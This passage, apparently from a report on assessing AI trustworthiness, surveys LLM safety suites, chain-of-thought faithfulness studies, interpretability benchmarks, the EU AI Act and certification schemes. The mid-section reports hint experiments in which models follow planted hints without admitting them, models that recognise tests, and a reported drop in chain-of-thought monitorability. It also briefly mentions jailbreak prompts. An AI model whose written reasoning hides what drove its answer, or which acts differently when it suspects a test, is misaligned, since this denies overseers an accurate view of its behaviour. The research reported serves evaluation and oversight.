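Most of the tools so far assume a network that chooses from a fixed list, such as a dozen diagnoses, but a large language model writes text. Its developer trains it to predict the next piece of text in huge collections of writing, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. A doctor can ask it to summarise a patient's record, draft a letter or suggest a diagnosis.

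Free text is hard to score. "Probably pneumonia" and "the X-ray suggests an infected lung" may deserve the same score, but a program that looks for the word "pneumonia" would accept only the first. The input may be a patient's whole record instead of one X-ray. A hospital may also use the same model to write discharge letters and answer patients' questions, and an assessor who has tested it on letters still knows little about its answers to patients. If the model works as an agent, the assessor has to judge a series of actions, such as database searches and orders.

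### Which of the earlier tools carry over?

Perturbation tests and comparisons between groups transfer best to large language models because they need only inputs and outputs. An assessor can reword a question and see whether the answer changes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a test of this kind with 13,000 questions. Newer models answered correctly 95% of the time when a question attributed a false belief to someone else, but only 62.6% of the time when the user stated the false belief as their own. A patient who has misunderstood their illness is more likely to write the second kind of question.

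Confidence scores work less well on language models. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step softmax gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. These probabilities depend on the wording as well as the answer. Suppose a model would reply "Pneumonia" with a probability of 0.5, "Likely pneumonia" with 0.3 and "Heart failure" with 0.2. Its total probability for pneumonia is 0.8, but finding that total requires grouping the replies that mean the same thing. The raw numbers may also be unavailable. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can read them all, as *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) notes, but a company that sells access over the internet may release few or none.

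An assessor can instead ask the model how sure it is. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) did this with agents that answered medical, financial and general questions. For some combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence poorly matched accuracy. TrustBench therefore corrects the confidence for past accuracy and combines it with checks made while the agent is working. The corrected confidence makes up 30% of the weight in the trust score, and the checks make up 70%. The tests used sets of questions, so they are weak evidence about an agent that can change a patient's record.

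Word attributions still work in principle, but they are slow and hard to interpret. LIME would have to run the model thousands of times on altered copies of a long record, and someone would have to decide which part of a 200-word reply it should explain. Researchers often look inside the model instead. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, compares ways of finding the parts of a model that matter for an output. Changing a part and watching the output gives the strongest evidence, but it takes the most computation, and the result can depend on how the researcher makes the change. Checking which parts are most active takes little computation, but a very active part may have no effect on the output. The survey recommends using the faster methods to find candidates and the slower ones to test them.

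Formal proof methods hardly work on large language models. The networks that sorted chatbot questions in the 2026 verification contest had about 4,000 parameters, while DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight language model, has 671 billion.

### The first trust suites

A language model's answer has no single label to compare it against, so researchers built suites, which are collections of prompts sorted by property, with a program to grade the replies. Two early ones are DecodingTrust (2023) and TrustLLM (2024), whose results Steinle used to test preference sampling. Three of DecodingTrust's eight properties are kinds of robustness. TrustLLM divides its six properties into 31 narrower ones, such as leaking private data and making up facts (hallucination). It also lists transparency and accountability but doesn't score them. Neither suite scores the quality of a model's explanations.

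*From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes both suites as snapshots of models at one point in time, but researchers still use TrustLLM's categories. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) applied four of them to a small model, Gemma-1.1-7B, and to compressed copies with many of the weights removed. One copy had nearly the same average score as the original (61.4% versus 64.0%), but its fairness score rose from 44.7% to 54.5% and its ethics score fell from 82.2% to 74.9%. In another copy, fairness fell to 24.4%. A hospital that shrinks a model to fit its own computers would have to test it again.

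Suites, like explanation measures, use the same words for different things. DecodingTrust counts resistance to deliberate attacks as robustness, while *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* counts it as safety.

### AILuminate and other suites in use in 2026

HELM Safety combines five public tests covering areas such as social bias and harmful requests. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on it, and Stanford HAI doubts that the combined test can still meaningfully distinguish the leading ones.

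AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is larger, with more than 24,000 prompts per language across 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation. MLCommons publishes half of the prompts for practice and keeps 12,000 private for the official test, so developers can't train a model on them. Several language models fine-tuned for the task then grade each reply as acceptable or as a violation.

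The final grade depends on how a system compares with reference systems:

| Grade | Share of replies that are violations |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Suppose the reference rate were 2%, or 240 violations in 12,000 replies. A system with 119 violations would be graded "very good" and one with 350 would be graded "good". A hospital might find either number unacceptable. A model's grade would fall if MLCommons switched to safer reference systems, even if the model's replies stayed the same.

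Leading systems scored at least "good" in the results that Stanford HAI reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored "very good" with external safety filters, and Phi 4, a small open-weight model, did so without filters. Both models are now old. A draft version of the suite adds jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Nearly every system did worse on these, some by a full grade or more. MLCommons doesn't name the models in the draft results, so buyers can't look up the one they plan to use.

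AILuminate, MLCommons's benchmark, grades a chatbot's reply to one prompt at a time. MLCommons therefore leaves out hazards that need a longer exchange, which it says include bias. It also acknowledges that automatic grading adds noise. The benchmark measures whether a chatbot gives harmful replies, so a high grade is no evidence that its medical advice is right.

Developers seldom publish comparable results. Stanford HAI looked for nine safety and responsibility benchmarks in the reports on seven leading models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the benchmarks. It also found that the standardised data needed to track progress in explainability doesn't exist.

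### Suites for medicine, finance and law

Some suites test what a particular profession needs. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) covers mental health. Its eight properties include privacy, fairness, whether a model recognises a crisis and directs the person to help, and whether it avoids simply agreeing with the user. The researchers tested 12 models and found shortcomings they shared. GPT-4.1 served as a judge, so the results depend partly on what that model rates as good support.

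*FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on financial tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on most of them, including safety, while DeepSeek-V3 was better at treating industries fairly. All 11 fell short on disclosure and on fiduciary duty, the obligation to put a client's interests first. A bank that looked only at a general safety grade could miss this weakness.

For law, the evidence comes mostly from tests of factual accuracy. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) cites work by Dahl and colleagues in which general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 88% of checkable questions about US case law. Those models are several generations old. A newer test, AA-Omniscience, has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law and health. Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates from 22% to 94% for 26 models. These rates are wrong answers as a share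 of the questions a model got wrong or declined to answer, rather than of all questions. For example, a model that gets 70 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 15 has a rate of 50%.

### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning may not show how the model actually reached its answer, even though it reads like the explanation that other networks lack. Researchers can test for this by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model uses it.

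Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered every question without a hint. It then answered again with a hint towards a particular wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believed it was correct. Other hints included a fake answer key and a claim that the model had chosen this option before. A case counted only if the model switched to the hinted option. The score is

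$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{switches where the reasoning admits the hint's influence}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

The five types of text hint produced 10,276 switches in 41,832 runs. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size predicted it poorly. It was 79.4% when the hint was an improperly obtained answer, but only 35.5% when the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer. Some of the switches may have been unrelated to the hint, because Young ran each question only once without one.

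A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select one option, so the answer had little need to discuss the hint.

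### Three graders, three results

These rates depend heavily on the grader. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A list of 38 keyword patterns gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to examine the cases the patterns missed raised the rate to 82.6%. Grading by Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. The table shows five of the models, with their rank among the 12 in brackets.

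| Model | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% (2nd) | 89.9% (1st) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

A buyer looking for the model with the most honest reasoning would choose Qwen3.5-27B on the first grader's results but might reject it on the second's. The first grader's keyword patterns count any mention of the hint as an acknowledgement, while the second grader, Sonnet, had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. If a model wrote "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then invented an argument for B, the patterns would count that as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet might not. For hints about the professor, the rate was 97.3% with the keyword patterns and 53.9% with Sonnet.

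Young doesn't claim that either grader is right, and no human checked the verdicts. The keyword results are also inconsistent, because the published rates for each type of hint average about 82%, not 74.4%. This doesn't affect the comparison in the table, whose figures add up.

Results from different teams are even harder to compare. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Using a Sonnet grader, Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the grader probably counted more responses as acknowledgments. Suites that use a model as judge face the same problem, and Cai and colleagues' experiment with plausible justifications showed that such judges can also become too lenient.

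### Predicting what the model will do next

Hint tests also need models that fall for hints, and better models do so less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers.

Suppose a language model says that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer and has to guess what the first would say about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

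$$\text{normalized simulatability gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%.

Mayne and colleagues used five predictors to test 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with gains ranging from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

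Most of the gain doesn't require special knowledge of the model being explained. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the substitutes were roughly nine-tenths as useful. The small difference is still evidence that a model's explanations contain information about that model that another model's explanations lack. But a high gain could largely reflect reasons that most models share, and a hospital may care more about a model's unusual reasons.

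The test also covers only yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, and an average can't rule out a rare, dangerous explanation. One advantage it has over most measures of explanations is that another team has already reused it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) applies it to models trained to reason more briefly.

Recent models often identify prompts as possible tests, so a good score may show how a model behaves when it identifies a possible test rather than how it behaves with patients or customers. Mayne and colleagues saw only occasional signs that models were identifying tests.

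### What developers report about reasoning

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that no single test of written reasoning is enough. Hint tests can catch reasons that a model makes up afterwards. A tester can check whether the answer depends on the reasoning by cutting or altering the reasoning and seeing whether performance drops. Rewording the reasoning while keeping its meaning can reveal information hidden in the exact wording. Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. None reported a full set of these tests, and their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

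The newest models may be harder to check than those in Young's study. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability is how well someone can detect a problem by reading the model's reasoning. The model could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Reading the reasoning is still useful, but results for older models may not apply to this one.

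Researchers with access to a model's weights can use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites experiments by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted whether a model would use a hint before the model wrote any reasoning. The probes were as accurate as a language model that read all of the reasoning afterwards. Few hospitals or banks could run such a probe, because most commercial models don't come with their weights.

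### What interpretability benchmarks can compare

*MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for methods that look inside language models. It compares them on two jobs, the first of which is finding a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to do a given task. *MIB* measures how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the whole model's behavior and scores each method by the area under the resulting curve, much like an insertion curve for pixels.

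The second job is to find where the model stores an intermediate result. Suppose the model adds 27 and 15, and a method identifies a location for the carried 1. The testers change the value there to 0. If the location is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. This test is much stricter than judging whether an explanation looks sensible, because the change must produce a particular wrong answer.

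In *MIB*, methods trained on labelled examples did best at the second job. Sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for splitting a model's internal values into separate concepts, did no better than the raw values. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest based on *MIB* in which entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and by dropping components whose effect was unstable.

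A developer can therefore choose an interpretability method using better evidence than a few convincing examples. But the second test works only when the testers know which intermediate result to look for. They can look for the carried digit in an addition problem, but nobody has a complete list of the steps a language model should go through before it advises a patient with chest pain.

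## What do regulators and certifiers accept as evidence, and how much of it can be automated?

Regulators have to decide what evidence to accept even though researchers still disagree about how to measure explanations. The most detailed general law is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which entered into force in August 2024. One reason for the law, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, is that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether someone was unfairly turned down for a job or a public benefit. The Act's main duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport.

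### What the AI Act requires

The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect and the metrics used to measure it. They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, when appropriate, state how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

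These rules would have helped a hospital considering the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained. The instructions would have had to mention that the network might perform worse on images from other hospitals, because this was foreseeable. But a provider that had never tested the network elsewhere could not say how much worse, and Article 13 doesn't require testing at any particular number of outside hospitals.

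The requirement is looser for explanations. The instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". Article 13 doesn't specify an explanation method, a measure of faithfulness or a minimum score. A provider could probably comply by supplying SHAP attributions and describing how to read them, even if the attributions weren't faithful to the network.

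Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. It doesn't define "appropriate", but requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. A developer might therefore need to run the attack tests described earlier, but the Act doesn't specify which attacks to use or how many images the network must still get right.

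Lawyers and engineers have both struggled with this wording. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the Act's legal terms with machine learning research in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, also notes that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that a provider that breaches its duties under the Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

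This vagueness is reasonable because a network that detects skin cancer needs different measures from one that predicts loan defaults, and any figure lawmakers had set in 2024 might already be too lenient. The Act leaves such details to technical standards, which experts can revise more easily than a law.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer relies on the output of certain high-risk systems for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected borrower would qualify if they considered that the decision had harmed their fundamental rights. The right covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), so a patient would have no such right over a scan-reading network that counts as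 high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. An applicant told only that the bank "used an AI system and considered your credit history" could not do this, because they would not know which record to check. Article 86 doesn't say how specific an explanation must be, and unlike the US rules on credit denials, it doesn't expressly require the stated reasons to be accurate.

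### The duties start in 2027 and 2028

Providers do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The duties for uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a product under EU safety law now start on 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, credit assessment falls into the first group and medical devices into the second.

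Article 86 was not itself postponed, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a rejected borrower probably can't rely on the article before then.

Lawmakers postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The delay also doesn't clarify what "appropriate" robustness means. But without the delay, providers would have had to meet the requirements with almost no standards to guide them, so the extra time is useful if the standards arrive.

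Some systems will be exempt for much longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model (Council of the European Union, 2026). A bank could therefore buy a credit model in 2030 that has never met the new requirements, if the provider sold the first copy in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

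This exemption could discourage improvements, because a provider that redesigned an old network to correct a serious weakness might then have to meet the full requirements.

### What the standards say

A harmonised standard is a technical document that EU standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows it, authorities presume that the provider's system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked for standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

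By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286, which took effect on 14 October according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It sets out how organisations in any sector should set up and maintain a quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Such a system can require a developer to plan tests, keep records and follow up complaints, but the developer could do all this carefully and still produce an inaccurate network. The standards bodies were still working on the other standards, so no harmonised standard yet covered how a provider should show that a network is accurate or robust enough.

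In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues analysed 38 documents from bodies such as ISO/IEC, IEEE and the EU. They concluded that legal requirements and technical standards give no clear instructions on which methods and metrics to use.

Some of these bodies describe what a good explanation should be like. In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI, one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. This is close to faithfulness, but NIST didn't choose a formula for it or set a minimum. NIST's better-known framework for managing AI risks is voluntary and also sets no minimum. The ISO and IEC technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, describes objectives and approaches rather than pass marks.

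IEEE comes closest to setting thresholds. IEEE 7001, its 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users and accident investigators. To reach one of the middle levels for users, a system must let them ask why it has just done something. An assessor can easily check that this function exists, but checking that its answers are faithful would still require one of the disputed measures.

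### Who examines the evidence

Under Article 43(2) of the EU AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring. This internal control procedure does not involve a notified body (an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments), so a bank that buys a credit model will often have to rely on evidence that nobody outside the provider has examined.

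Where the law requires a notified body, that body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation under the European Commission's *Annex VII*. Many medical devices already need approval from such a body, and AI in those devices will go through the same process. To avoid duplicate work, the Commission may limit some of the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two sets of rules.

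The AI Act mostly doesn't apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the 2026 regulation requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. It sets no deadline for those rules, whereas the corresponding requirements for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028. Forster and colleagues note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency already has guidance on machine learning that covers each stage from development to operation. An aircraft maker could offer formal proofs like those for the networks that estimate how long a part will last, but the amended law doesn't specify whether regulators should require them or how many would be enough.

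Self-assessment encourages checklists, which are easy to automate. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* offers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A program could find the test report and tick the box. But someone still has to read the report, because the network may have done badly in the test, or the test may have left out the conditions that matter most.

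Some links between engineering tools and legal duties are also weak. The appliedAI Institute lists containerisation, which means packaging software with everything it needs to run, among the practices that support Article 15. Containerisation helps a network run the same way on every computer, but the network can still be more accurate at one hospital than another. The institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* connects explanation methods to several parts of Article 13. These methods can supply the information the article requires, but an assessor would have to check separately whether it is correct.

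### A certification scheme, step by step

Forster and colleagues tried to connect the law to actual tests. With the Swiss certification company CertX, they turned the 38 documents into a list of objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance" that an applicant must provide. These include working procedures, documents, and technical methods such as robustness tests.

The table follows an application through the scheme. The last column is based on the paper's description of each step.

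| Step | What happens | Automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the risk | The applicant rates the system as minimal, limited or high risk, and the certifier checks the rating | Human judgement |
| Describe the use | The applicant explains what the AI does in the larger system and sets its operational design domain | Human judgement |
| Set up the requirements | The certifier copies a standard project in Jira, a task-tracking program, and adapts it to the applicant's system | Partly |
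| Choose the measures | The applicant picks performance metrics, states the expected results and justifies the choice | Human judgement |
| Run the technical tests | Software retrains and tests the model whenever its code or data change, and stores the results | Automated |
| Assess the explanations | Software computes statistics, and reviewers judge whether the explanations suit their audience | Partly |
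| Assess human oversight | The assessor checks that people can monitor the system and correct it | Mostly human judgement |
| Decide on the certificate | The certifier compares the evidence with the means of compliance | Human judgement |
| Monitor after release | Software tracks the system's performance, and people respond to problems | Partly |

The technical tests use open-source libraries, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and cover ordinary inputs, inputs with larger disturbances, and inputs from outside the intended use. For a network that detects vehicles on construction sites, these might be a clear photograph, a foggy one and a picture of a ship. The researchers identified 95 technical methods and more than 55 metrics for reliability. They selected 50 methods and 35 metrics for practical tests, leaving out the rest partly because some took too long or cost too much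 to run.

When this step is automated, the software repeats the tests after every retraining and records which version of the model and data produced each result. A certifier can use this record to check that the applicant did not quietly change the model after a bad result.

The hardest decision comes earlier, when the applicant states the expected results. Suppose an applicant says that a skin-cancer network should find 80% of melanomas, and it finds 82%. The software can confirm that the network met its target, but not that 80% is good enough for patients. The certifier has to judge the applicant's justification for the target, and certifiers might disagree.

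Explanations raise a similar problem. Two of the scheme's example requirements are precise, but they apply to models that are easy to explain. For a decision tree, the applicant lists the branches that led to the output, and for a linear regression, the inputs with the largest coefficients. A more general requirement, which would also apply to neural networks, is to document explanation methods suited to the people who will use them. The paper also proposes that applicants evaluate these methods with statistics and human reviewers, but it doesn't set a minimum faithfulness score.

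Counting the requirements gives a rough idea of the limits of automation:

| Topic | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

Human oversight accounts for 62 of the 139 objectives (45%), and Forster and colleagues describe it as hard to automate because it depends on how people interact with the system. Reliability accounts for 40% of the means of compliance and is much easier to test with software, though some of its requirements call for procedures and documents. The scheme doesn't yet cover data privacy or fairness, which the researchers say has no universally accepted metrics. Adding these could reduce the share that software can handle.

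The researchers tried the workflow on two computer-vision systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. This shows that the software can run on realistic cases. But the paper doesn't report whether either system would have earned a certificate, or whether two certifiers would have agreed, so it is weak evidence about how reliable the final decisions are.

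### Certificates and toolkits on offer today

Companies can already buy certification through TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture between the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA, a software research centre and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz. The process starts with an initial assessment and an analysis of what is missing. A technical inspection follows, and then TÜV AUSTRIA decides on certification. According to TRUSTIFAI's press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), the process also covers secure software development and data protection, and checks whether a system has the quality required for a defined use.

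In the press release, TRUSTIFAI's managing director, Michael Weberberger, says that trust comes from verifiable evidence, not self-assessment, and that companies needn't wait for the official standards. An independent inspection may well find faults that the developer missed. But the press release is advertising, and it doesn't include the pass marks or the number of systems that failed. The certificate also doesn't bring the legal presumption of conformity that comes with meeting a harmonised standard. TRUSTIFAI's experts help write the European standards, so its tests should prepare companies reasonably well for them, but a company might still have to repeat some of the work.

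The German research organisation Fraunhofer has published an assessment catalogue that developers can use themselves. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and privacy. Forster and colleagues single it out for combining procedures with technical methods. The developer analyses the risks in each area, sets targets and argues that the chosen measures meet them. This fits the assessment to the particular use, but much of the work is written argument.

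Singapore's AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, gives software a larger role. Its open-source toolkit tests for fairness, robustness and explainability, and the company being assessed answers questions about its procedures for the remaining principles. The process produces a report, not a pass or fail. For explainability, the toolkit can produce SHAP attributions, which a developer could check for signs that the model relies on a shortcut, but it doesn't certify that the attributions are faithful.

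AI Verify is probably the better choice for a bank that wants to run the same tests on several loan models. The Fraunhofer approach would be more useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a network is safe enough for a particular ward, because it requires linking each test to a possible harm. Neither gives the hospital a generally accepted level of risk.

### What holds back independent assessment

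The main obstacle is the limits of existing audit tools rather than a shortage of software. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2025) examined 435 AI audit tools and drew on interviews with 35 people who carry out audits. It found that many of the tools help to set standards or evaluate systems, but that they often fall short when the aim is to hold someone accountable. It called for more tools for other parts of an audit, from discovering harms to campaigning for change. For example, a fairness library can measure a gap in approval rates, but it can't find the rejected applicants who never complained or make the bank correct its model.

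Forster and colleagues raise a related concern that it isn't entirely clear which technical toolboxes are suitable for showing compliance, because researchers mostly developed them separately from the legal and certification frameworks. A Quantus score might help a developer compare two explanation methods, but a regulator would need to know what the score proves about compliance with the duty in Article 13.

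In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies in AI assurance, the business of measuring and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. They contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the department thought this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. Independent firms were only a small part of the market, even though they are best placed to verify a developer's claims.

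The roadmap identifies several barriers, including doubts about the quality of assurance services, a shortage of skilled people and limited access to information about the systems. Better software could save assessors some time, but it wouldn't give them access to that information. Customers also struggle to judge the assessors. Without agreed thresholds, a firm can defend approving a weak network almost as easily as rejecting it.

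### Can trustworthiness be reduced to measurements?

THEMIS 5.0 (2026), an EU-funded research project, argues that better measures of technical performance wouldn't be enough to establish trustworthiness, because a system's effects also depend on the people who use it, their skills, and the rules and habits of their organisation. The project's policy brief makes 22 recommendations, including that developers should involve users and other affected people throughout a system's life, assess ethical and legal risks continuously, and define fairness for each use instead of treating it as a universal score.

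Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. The same sepsis model needed very different alarm settings at different US health systems, and clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did worse when they saw a biased model's predictions, even with explanations. Testing the network alone would have missed both problems. Affected people can also point out harms that developers never thought to measure. For example, a nurse might know that staff ignore alarms during a shift change, which no robustness test would reveal.

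One objection to accepting claims without measurements is that nobody can check them. A vendor can easily say that it "engaged with stakeholders" or has "strong governance". A developer that defines fairness for its own system may choose the definition that makes the system look best, as a lender could with explanation measures. Huge consultations could also use up money that the developer might have spent on tests at more hospitals.

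This reply is right about vague claims, but it goes too far if "measurement" means only a score that software computes. An inspector can watch a doctor try to overrule a network, and a hospital can record how often staff ignore the network's alarms. These observations are evidence about people and procedures, and others can repeat them.

THEMIS 5.0's view of fairness is also compatible with measurement. A bank could ask borrowers and regulators which differences in treatment matter most, choose a definition before it sees the results, and then use Fairlearn to calculate the gap. A regulator could make abuse harder by requiring every lender to report results under a few set definitions, while allowing lenders to add others that suit their customers.
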